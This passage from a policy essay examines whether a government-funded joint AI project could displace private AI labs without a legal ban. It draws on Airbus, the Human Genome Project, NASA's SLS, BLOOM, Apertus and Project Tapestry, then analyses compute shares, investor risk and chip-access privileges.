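France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build a wide-body airliner, the A300, and set up Airbus the following year. Spain and Britain joined later. The governments paid for nearly all of the A300's development through launch aid. This is a loan that the manufacturer repays from a levy on each aircraft it sells, so the government loses its money if the aircraft doesn't sell.

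Gellman Research Associates, in a study for the US Department of Commerce, counted about $13.5 billion of government support for Airbus by 1989, or about $26 billion with interest at commercial rates. The $13.5 billion is worth roughly $35 billion today, about what the European AI plan by Juijn and colleagues would spend in three years.

The investment looked like a mistake for most of the 1970s. The A300 entered service in 1974, and by 1977 unsold aircraft were standing outside the factory in Toulouse. Airbus then lent four to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines rent-free for six months, and Eastern ordered 23. Airbus made its first operating profit around 1990. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, and in 2024 it delivered 766 to Boeing's 348.

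Lockheed left the market too early for Airbus to have been the main cause. When Lockheed announced its withdrawal in 1981, Airbus had been selling well for only about three years. Lockheed's TriStar competed with the similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10, and there weren't enough buyers for both. The TriStar's only engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, went bankrupt in 1971, which delayed the aircraft, and the US government had to guarantee $250 million of Lockheed's loans. Lockheed built 250 TriStars, about half of what it needed to break even, and lost around $2.5 billion.

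Airbus probably did much more damage to McDonnell Douglas. Its A320 competed with the MD-80, and when the larger MD-11 fell short of its promised range, Singapore Airlines cancelled its order and bought the A340 instead. But McDonnell Douglas had also weakened itself by updating old designs rather than developing an entirely new airliner after the DC-10, while Boeing kept investing. Boeing bought the company in 1997, and American regulators allowed the merger because they no longer considered McDonnell Douglas a meaningful competitor in airliners.

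The subsidies probably helped Airbus more by keeping it in business than by lowering its prices. In 1992 the United States and Europe agreed to limit launch aid to a third of an aircraft's development cost. The economists Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated in 2004 that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement. A discount of that size would not ruin a healthy competitor. Launch aid let Airbus bring out one model after another during two decades in which a private company would probably have run out of money.

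In 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization about European launch aid for Airbus, and the European Union complained about American support for Boeing. The WTO found that both sides had broken its rules and that Boeing had lost sales because of the launch aid. It allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019, and allowed the EU to put tariffs on about $4 billion of American goods a year in 2020. Both sides suspended the tariffs in 2021. A case that takes 15 years would not stop a joint AI project in time to save its competitors, though it might lead to tariffs on the members' exports in other industries.

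### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read all 3 billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for $3 billion. The US government paid for most of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the largest centre outside the United States. In 1996 the project's laboratories agreed to publish new stretches of DNA online within 24 hours.

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the maker of the leading DNA sequencing machines announced a new company, soon called Celera, that would read the human genome within three years for $300 million or less. Celera planned to sell drug companies and universities subscriptions to its database and to patent some of the genes it found.

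The Wellcome Trust responded within days by nearly doubling its funding for the public project. The project's leaders then brought forward their target for a rough draft, eventually to 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public draft cost about $300 million, so the two sides' budgets for this stage were similar. The public project finished the full sequence in April 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

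Free data made Celera's database much harder to sell, since customers could get most of the same information a little later for nothing. In March 2000, President Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair called for free access to raw genome data, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth in a day. The company had raised more than $900 million weeks earlier, so it did not run out of cash. But Venter left in January 2002, Celera turned to developing drugs, and in 2005 it ended the subscriptions and gave its data to the public. Some customers had kept paying until then, partly for Celera's software and its notes on what the genes did.

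Each side used the other's work. Celera downloaded the public data, cut it into short pieces and combined it with its own. Public data made up over a third of its published draft. Leaders of the public project argued in 2002 that Celera could not have assembled the genome independently, but Celera's scientists disputed this. The public laboratories bought hundreds of sequencing machines from Celera's parent company, which profited from both sides. Nvidia would be in a similar position if a joint AI project competed with private labs.

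Open access also led to more research. The economist Heidi Williams compared genes that the public project had sequenced first with genes that only Celera held, usually for no more than two years. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20–30%.

The race also had a fixed end. Once a good human genome was freely available, few customers needed to buy another.

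### The Space Launch System and commercial rockets

In 2010 the US Congress told NASA to build a giant rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), and have it ready by the end of 2016. It also told NASA to use existing Space Shuttle contracts and parts where it could, which protected jobs in many states. A few months later SpaceX, a private company, announced a smaller rocket, the Falcon Heavy.

| | Space Launch System | Falcon Heavy |
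|---|---|---|
| Planned first flight | 2016 | 2013 |
| Actual first flight | November 2022 | February 2018 |
| Development cost | About $24 billion by first flight | Over $500 million |
| Cost or price of one launch | $2.2 billion | About $150 million |
| Payload to low orbit | 95 tonnes | 64 tonnes |

In 2022, NASA's inspector general put the cost of each SLS rocket at $2.2 billion, excluding development, the crew capsule and the launch site. At that price, launching a tonne would cost about $23 million on the SLS, compared with $2.3 million on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Both rockets were five or six years late. Falcon Heavy reused the design of SpaceX's earlier Falcon 9, which explains some of its low development cost. The SLS can send a crew capsule to the Moon in one launch, which Falcon Heavy was not designed to do.

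NASA had helped create this competitor. Starting in 2006, it paid SpaceX $396 million to help develop Falcon 9 and a cargo capsule, and in 2008 it ordered 12 deliveries to the International Space Station for $1.6 billion. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy when it won that order. NASA later estimated that developing Falcon 9 under its traditional contracts would have cost almost $4 billion, compared with the roughly $300 million SpaceX spent. In 2021, NASA chose SpaceX to build a Moon lander for astronauts who would travel on the SLS.

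NASA eventually moved one of its own missions from the public rocket to the private one. Congress had required it to launch Europa Clipper, a probe to one of Jupiter's moons, on the SLS. After Congress relaxed the requirement, NASA bought a Falcon Heavy launch for $178 million, and the probe left in October 2024. Yet when the White House proposed in 2025 to retire the SLS after its third flight, Congress provided $4.1 billion for two more. A joint AI project could likewise continue for years after private labs had overtaken it, if enough legislators had contractors in their districts.

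NASA came close to displacing private rockets with the Space Shuttle. In the early 1980s, the US government planned to launch nearly all its satellites on the Shuttle, and NASA charged commercial customers less than a flight cost. American rocket makers began to shut down their production lines. After the Shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the government had few other rockets to use, so it ordered private rockets again. It also banned the Shuttle from launching most commercial satellites. The government could displace private rockets because it was their main customer and could move its launches to the Shuttle, not because the Shuttle was cheaper to fly.

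### BLOOM, Apertus and Project Tapestry

Public bodies have also built language models, though on far smaller budgets than the leading labs. BLOOM, released in July 2022, was meant to give researchers an open alternative to OpenAI's GPT-3. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a grant of time on a French public supercomputer grew into a collaboration with more than 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries, of whom hundreds contributed directly. The model's documentation, reproduced in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the model's funders as the French government, the AI company Hugging Face and the contributors' own employers.

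Switzerland's Apertus followed in September 2025, developed by two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. The programme behind it, the Swiss AI Initiative, started with 20 million Swiss francs and over 10 million hours of chip time. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists about 100 people, 17 of them in the core team.

| | BLOOM | Apertus |
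|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 176 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 366 billion | 15 trillion |
| Chips used at once | 384 | Up to 4,096 |
| Chip-hours | 1.1 million | About 6 million |
| Length of main training run | 3.5 months | About 3 months |
| Training compute | About 4 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Share of GPT-4's compute | 2% | A third |

The BLOOM compute figure uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. GPT-4 finished training a month after BLOOM's release. Apertus used 17 times as much compute as BLOOM, an increase of about 2.5-fold a year, while compute for the largest private runs grew roughly fourfold a year. By the time Apertus came out, xAI's Grok 3 had already used about 60 times as much compute as Apertus.

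The chip time for Apertus's main training run would have cost about $12 million at the price OpenAI paid for compute in 2025, and OpenAI expects to spend that much roughly every two hours in 2026.

#### Performance at release

BLOOM performed about as well as OPT-175B, the open model it most resembled, which Meta had released two months earlier. Le Scao and colleagues found that, on English-language tests, BLOOM generally did worse than OPT-175B when the models were given no worked examples, and as well or better when they were given one. But a Stanford comparison later that year placed BLOOM far below OpenAI's best available model. BLOOM's training had been spread over 46 human languages, and OpenAI had also trained its model to follow instructions.

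Apertus scored clearly lower than private open-weight models of the same size that were nine months to a year older. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published the scores below, in per cent.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
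| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Common sense in several languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Qwen3-8B, though only about a ninth the size of Apertus, averaged higher in mathematics and programming. The Apertus team attributes part of this gap to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which most of the other models had received and Apertus had not. The team also left out data whose owners had objected to AI training, while many private developers were less strict. Apertus did best in languages other than English, where the team had invested most.

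An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, says the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). That is one person's estimate, but it fits the benchmark scores. Public models have therefore been much further behind the frontier than the best private open-weight models, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also puts about four months behind.

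#### Working on a shared supercomputer

Part of the difficulty came from using a machine built for many kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) contrasts it with the uniform, single-purpose clusters that companies run. The engineers had to fix slow storage, driver faults and operating system crashes before large runs were stable. Preparing the training text slowed the file system for other scientists. When the project contacted websites to check whether their owners allowed AI training, it sent so many requests that internet providers' systems flagged a possible attack. A joint project with its own data centres would avoid most of this, but one that borrowed time on public machines, as the European Future AI Initiative plans to, might not.

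#### Use since release

BLOOM had more influence through its methods and its people than through its users. Bloomberg based BloombergGPT's design on BLOOM's. The project also trained staff for Mistral, a French private lab that would later compete with OpenAI. By 2023, at least three of BLOOM's main contributors, including Teven Le Scao, were working there.

Apertus has found more users. It had passed four million downloads by September 2026, according to Ibrahim, and its community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate official documents, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. But Liip, a Zurich digital agency that tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions, has not used it in client projects because it didn't consider the model ready.

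The team has kept improving the model. Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* describes the version released in July 2026, which was trained further from the original models and added image and audio support and a reasoning mode. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the privacy company Proton agreed in September to share with the team feedback that users of its AI assistant volunteer. This gives a public project some of the information that private labs get from their customers.

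Apertus is weak evidence that a public project would fail against private labs, because it was never meant to beat them. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is trustworthy, transparent AI rather than competition with private frontier models.

#### Project Tapestry

Project Tapestry aims to build a frontier model. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, launched it in April 2026, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. The project's members would train one model without pooling their data. Each site would train a copy on its own data and send only the model's weights to the other sites, which would merge them.

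The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports the first results. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained and adjusted shared models this way. The participants included Monash University and BharatGen, an AI programme backed by the Indian government. Training continued when a site lost its connection, but merging the sites' weights half as often, with the same total training, made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had better chips and connections than the Australian one, finished its data first and learned little from its partner. A coalition of countries with very different amounts of compute would face the same problem on a larger scale.

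The AI Alliance's Project Tapestry planned to train a small model by the end of 2026 and to attempt frontier scale from summer 2027 at the earliest, if it finds enough compute, data and money. Until it can build its own base model, it expects to start from an existing open-weight one, according to its technical website. It therefore depends for now on the kind of private developer it hopes to overtake.

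### How the cases compare with frontier AI

| | Pace of technical change | Private rival's budget | Product given away? | States the main customers? | Private rivals left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Slow | Similar | No | No, though states owned some airlines | Yes, partly because of Airbus |
| Human Genome Project | Fast, with a fixed goal | Similar | Yes | No, but they funded many of the users | Yes |
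| Space Launch System | Moderate | Much smaller | No | Yes | No |
| BLOOM and Apertus | Very fast | Hundreds of times larger | Yes | No | No |
| A joint AI project | Very fast | Larger, unless governments spend far more than planned | Undecided | No | Unknown |

Frontier AI, like airliner manufacturing, has enormous development costs and few producers. A government willing to bear losses for 20 years could keep a joint project alive in either industry. But AI changes much faster. Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967, and the company still builds updated versions, so Airbus could enter with the A320 20 years later and still find a large market. On Vercel's gateway, most AI usage goes to models less than six months old. Tolerating losses would help a joint AI project only if it kept up with its rivals in the meantime.

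AI is more like genome data in how easily it can spread. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a free public model could reach every customer at once, as the genome did. Celera also depended heavily on one database, much as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling access to their models. But the public genome project had been running for eight years and had about as much money as Celera for the decisive stage. None of the planned European AI projects has a budget close to OpenAI's.

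AI development would resemble the genome race more closely if AGI turned out to be a fixed goal and nobody needed a better model once it was reached. Some advocates of a joint project seem to expect something like this. That outcome is hard to rely on when planning, because even an AI that could do nearly all human work might soon face a cheaper or more capable competitor.

NASA's Space Launch System (SLS) shows that a much larger public budget doesn't guarantee a better product. Its lesson for AI is limited because Congress decided much of the design and was not trying to put SpaceX out of business. Governments also buy a large share of rocket launches but only a small share of AI services, so private labs could survive losing government customers.

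These cases are not a random sample, and a fuller list would probably contain more failures. Airbus is famous largely because it succeeded, and advocates of public AI projects cite it more often than Quaero, a Franco-German search engine. France's president, Jacques Chirac, promoted Quaero in 2005 as a rival to Google, but Germany withdrew within two years and the project became a research programme with no effect on Google's business. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $400 million between 1982 and 1992 on specialised computers for AI, but ordinary commercial machines improved faster.

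A list of displaced competitors would leave out some of the successes of public projects, because companies that never entered a market are hard to count. The US government has given away satellite navigation signals since the 1980s, and nobody knows how many private companies would otherwise have tried to sell them.

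## Could a public project displace private labs without a legal ban?

A joint project probably couldn't displace private labs just by spending money, because the labs and their investors could respond faster than governments could build. A US-led project might do so if it also received most of the world's new AI chips. But then no private lab could lawfully buy enough chips to keep up, so giving the project that priority would work much like a ban.

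### The argument that scale is enough

If a joint project had several times as much compute as any lab and trained better models as a result, the labs would start to lose researchers, who want to work on the best systems, and customers, who want to use them. The labs would then earn too little to pay for their next models, and investors would eventually stop covering the difference. Bostrom imagines an extreme version, in which one American company's lead is so large that competing with it is obviously futile.

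To displace private labs, the project would have to win enough customers that the labs could no longer cover their costs. According to Forethought's 2024 paper on centralisation, two projects can split AI revenue and both cover their costs if that revenue is more than double the cost of training. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on research compute and kept about 81 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for the compute that served customers. A lab like that needs sales of about $8 billion a quarter, or 30% of the two companies' total, to cover its research compute.

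A joint project could therefore take up to 40% of those sales and leave enough to support two such labs, or up to 70% and leave enough for one. Salaries and other costs would lower both figures, while growth in the market would raise them. Even if the project exceeded those limits, investors might keep a lab going. OpenAI had only 37% of the two companies' sales that quarter and lost $10.9 billion, but it kept training models.

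### How the labs would respond

The labs would have plenty of warning of a public project, because governments debate budgets in public and a data centre takes a year or two to build after they agree. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models a further delay, in which each tenfold increase in the stock of compute adds a year to lead times, pushing a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Delays would slow the labs' growth too, but they already have large stocks of chips and can move some of them to training. Epoch AI thought this could let them increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

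Labs could also merge. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 1.7 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and the five leading labs together had 3.5 times as much. A merger of all five would therefore have cancelled out a public project's threefold advantage over OpenAI. Competition authorities might try to block such a merger, although a government building its own near-monopoly would find that hard to justify.

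A public project could also cut prices. ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank critical of city-owned broadband, concedes that private companies sometimes cut prices or slightly raise speeds when a city opens its own network, but argues that they then invest less in the long term. A price war could also reduce AI labs' long-term investment, unless investors made up for the lost income. It would also reduce the income of a joint project that sold its models.

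Keeping staff would be cheaper. Paying 500 key researchers an extra $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, about five days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

Lobbying might cost even less. In 2011 North Carolina restricted city-owned broadband networks after lobbying by cable companies. The federal telecoms regulator tried to override the law, but a federal court sided with the state. According to Pomona College's *Q&A* with the economist Kyle Wilson, one city with a very successful network had to stop serving its neighbours.

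AI labs may have less lobbying power than some other industries. Bostrom notes that American defence contractors protect themselves by hiring former officials and spreading their factories across important political districts. AI labs employ few people relative to their value, and voters may blame them for job losses. But they can warn politicians about Chinese competition, and many voters have money in the stock market. Belfield wrote that technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that no US government would want to crash the market by stopping them from profiting from AI. Belfield and MacAskill propose letting companies share in the project's profits to try to avoid this fight.

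### What their governments would do

If a middle-power project threatened the sales of American labs, the US government could help the labs with contracts and quick permits, or restrict the project's supply of chips. The member countries' own leverage over the chip supply chain would offer some protection.

A US-led project would have less to fear from the US government but more to fear from China. Forethought warns that China might speed up its own work and also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan.

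### Would an announcement frighten investors?

Investors care about profits years ahead, so a credible plan to spend $200 billion a year could hurt the labs before the project had trained a model. The American and British leaders made Celera's shares fall sharply in 2000 just by calling for free genome data.

But investors will accept a high risk of losing everything if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose they want to double their money in five years, a return of about 15% a year. They expect a lab's shares to triple if it survives and to become worthless if the joint project displaces it. If p is the probability of displacement, the investment is still worthwhile as long as:

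3 × (1 − p) ≥ 2

Investors would therefore keep funding the lab until they thought the public project had more than a one-in-three chance of displacing it. If they could recover half their money if the lab failed, that threshold would rise to 40%. A new public organisation with no record of building frontier models would struggle to convince investors that its chances were that good.

Anthropic's share sale gives some idea how investors treat political risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the prospectus warned of lost revenue, disruption and damage to the company's reputation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning about "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's safety views. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include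 human extinction*, reports that the risk factors also include the Pentagon and human extinction. Despite these warnings and the suspension of Anthropic's best models in June, investors paid more for the shares than the company had planned to charge. However, prospectuses list even remote risks, and a general warning worries investors less than a competitor with $200 billion a year would.

The announcement could instead prompt private labs to invest early, as companies sometimes do to win customers before a public competitor arrives or to discourage it from entering. Wilson (2025), in *Does Public Competition Crowd Out Private Investment?*, modelled these decisions for American broadband. City-owned networks deterred more private investment in fibre than they prompted. But in the model, banning them would cost consumers and the city-owned networks $27 billion over ten years, while private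 companies would gain $23 billion.

AI labs have more reason to race than broadband companies do. A town may not have enough customers for two fibre networks, so a company that builds one may never earn its money back if a public network follows. A lab can sell worldwide as soon as it finishes a model. It may also believe that whoever automates AI research first will stay ahead, which would make the years before the public project opens the most important time to spend.

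Such a race would increase the danger that many supporters want the project to reduce. MacAskill accepts that much larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade" that for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. But if governments announced the project and then failed to fund it, they might speed up the labs without gaining any control.

### Why MacAskill and MAGIC include a ban

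MacAskill's plan combines larger training runs with a ban because each deals with different competitors. The ban stops rival frontier training in member countries, including by American labs, but doesn't bind countries that stay out. The larger runs are meant to put the project well ahead of those countries and make companies want to work on it. The plan Forethought published also offers countries that stay out but stop frontier training cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity. Countries that refuse to stop would lose all AI-related trade.

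Relying on size alone would be risky. Zhipu seems to have made up for a lack of compute, and a private lab that did so equally well could keep up with a project three times its size. Size is also becoming more expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, about 2% of the nine founders' yearly output. He doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much on one project. A run ten times larger would cost about 20% of the founders' yearly output.

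The proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP would already affect the leading labs. Grok 3 used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, and if the largest runs have grown fourfold a year since then, they now use about five times the limit. Members allowed to exceed it would have to accept checks that the new model could not automate much AI research. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

Hausenloy and colleagues make exclusivity central to MAGIC for a different reason. They fear that an advanced AI system could become dangerous during training, so testing finished models would be too late. They conclude that governments must control who trains such models. A monopoly would also protect MAGIC's slower methods from competition and help it recruit, because only MAGIC could offer researchers work on the most advanced systems.

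MAGIC's own research could make the ban harder to maintain. If its scientists found ways to get the same abilities from smaller models, anyone who obtained those methods could use them to make the largest models far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting research before sharing it, even with member countries. They also expect the compute limit to be lowered as methods improve, so the ban would gradually cover smaller developers.

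*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a joint project as one of the conditions for relaxing an international halt to frontier development. It assumes the original restrictions would still apply to everyone outside the project. This would avoid a race during the project's first years, because the labs would already have stopped. But the paper warns that the project might need unprecedented cooperation between states, and could become powerful relative to any one of them.

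### The case for a competitor without a ban

Few governments seem close to supporting a ban. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those measures would regulate private labs rather than replace them. Bostrom also doubts that the capable states would agree to stop their own projects. If they did agree, he thinks they might equally accept a single private company with shareholders around the world, so a ban would not necessarily require a public project.

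Opponents also think a successful ban could be dangerous. Forethought's 2024 paper doubts that a single project's checks and balances would hold once the project became very powerful. It suggests regulating several projects instead, for example by requiring each to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. Belfield supports an allied project but accepts that moving from about four frontier developers to one could stifle different approaches to building AI.

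A public competitor could be useful without displacing private labs. Reddel and Pataki want a European project to make AI more trustworthy and to serve society instead of shareholders. They think it could quickly overtake private labs in areas such as safety, where the labs invest much less than they do in making models more capable. It could also pay dividends to its members or reinvest its income in research. Wilson's broadband results suggest that customers can gain from a public competitor even when private companies invest less.

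The money might do more good elsewhere, though. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, focuses on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Time is also short. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports a warning from an EU envoy in late November. Even the later deadline, May 2028, falls just before the EU's gigafactories are due to open.

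People disagree about a ban partly because they have different aims. A public project competing without special privileges could widen public access to AI but do little to slow its development.

### When does a privilege become a ban?

Belfield doesn't consider exclusive chip sales to an allied project a ban, but points out that companies can't compete for long by stockpiling AI chips because the chips become outdated quickly. A lab that could buy only the project's old chips might train one more frontier model, but would then fall steadily behind.

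Hastings-Woodhouse describes a "de-facto ban" in which the US government uses the Defense Production Act to take most of the available compute. The labs would stay private, but the result could resemble nationalisation.

Experts dispute whether the government could use the Act this way, and the labs would have strong arguments in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Act does give the president some control over scarce materials, so judges would have to decide how far that authority goes. In recent years the Court has also required clear permission from Congress for some government decisions of great economic importance. The government could probably defend an order for chips that the project planned to use more easily than an order meant to keep chips from everyone else.

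The public project's privileges amount to a ban in practice if a lab with money and customers has no lawful way to get enough chips and power to train a frontier model. If the lab can still get them at a higher price, the project has a privilege but the lab has not been banned. A lab that could still buy chips but closes because customers prefer a free public model has lost to a competitor.

The test applies to a project that receives a fixed share of new chips each year. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows from 100 units to 300 in one year and 900 in the next, and each leading lab starts with 15 units. To keep quadrupling its compute each year, a lab needs 45 new units in the first year and 180 in the second.

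| Project's share of new chips | Units left in year 1 | Units left in year 2 | Labs that could keep quadrupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 3 |
| 25% | 150 | 450 | 2 |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | 1 |
| 75% | 50 | 150 | None |

If the share were above 70%, no lab could keep quadrupling its compute for both years, no matter what it paid. If labs needed only to triple their compute, the limit would be 85%. Both limits are generous to the labs because they assume that nobody else needs chips. At 75%, one lab could still buy enough chips to quadruple in the first year but not in the second, so the same privilege can pass the test in one year and fail it in the next.

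Reserving public sites for the project would still leave private labs lawful ways to get electricity. Ordering every utility to refuse the labs new connections would not, unless they could generate their own power. Moving abroad would count as a lawful alternative only if export rules also allowed the chips to leave the country.

### Six versions of the project

The table compares the two reference cases with three levels of privilege. With money only, the project buys chips and power like anyone else. With priority access, its orders are filled first, and with exclusive access, private labs cannot get the newest chips. The table assumes that the project keeps its best models secret or sells them.

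| Project | Highest plausible standard | Assumption that matters most | Labs outside the member countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-power, money only | Parity once | Members spend several times what they have planned | American and Chinese labs carry on |
| Middle-power, priority access | Lasting parity | The United States allows chip sales to continue | They carry on with slightly fewer chips |
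| Middle-power, exclusive access | Lasting parity | Members withhold machines and memory despite American retaliation | American labs use existing chips and get help from Washington |
| US-led, money only | A lasting lead of a few months | The budget grows as fast as the labs' spending | Chinese labs carry on and copy what they can |
| US-led, priority access | Unprofitability for weaker labs | The government also limits what leading labs can buy | Chinese labs speed up, and others find chips scarcer |
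| US-led, exclusive access | Deterrence within member countries | Congress and the courts support it | China continues with its own chips |

Even with a larger European budget, a middle-power project might not be able to match the labs more than once. Belfield cites reports from 2024 that the European Commission was considering €100 billion over five to seven years. That would be between a third and a half of OpenAI's expected compute bill for 2026, which has been tripling each year. Priority access to chips could make lasting parity possible by protecting the project from shortages, but its members would still have to pay for the chips.

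Exclusive access would do little to help a middle-power project, because its members don't control the companies that design the leading chips. They could reserve their own land, electricity and data for the project, but American labs could manage without these. Cutting off Nvidia's supplies would hurt the labs eventually, but it would also reduce the number of chips available to the project.

With enough money, a US-led project could stay a few months ahead of private labs. Giving away its best models would reduce the labs' profits further but give up much of that lead. Priority access to chips could make weaker labs unprofitable, since the strongest would outbid them for the remaining supply. Only exclusive access to chips would be likely to deter investors throughout the member countries, and it would fail the test for a lawful alternative once the labs' existing chips became outdated.

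Some companies in friendly countries would also have to stop frontier training. France is not among the nine founding countries MacAskill proposes, so the French lab Mistral would start outside the project. If France joined, Mistral would need the project's approval for a frontier training run. If France stayed out, it would not have members' right to buy frontier chips, and it would lose access to AI-related trade if Mistral trained above the limit without permission.

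China would be much harder to stop than private labs. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, but Bostrom points out that Intelsat did not prevent the Soviet Union and its allies from building a rival satellite network. Several other countries also launched their own satellites. Belfield argues that a state that can't win an AI race can accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to escalate. Even if a US-led project had closed every private frontier lab in its member countries, it could slow down safely only while it stayed ahead of China.
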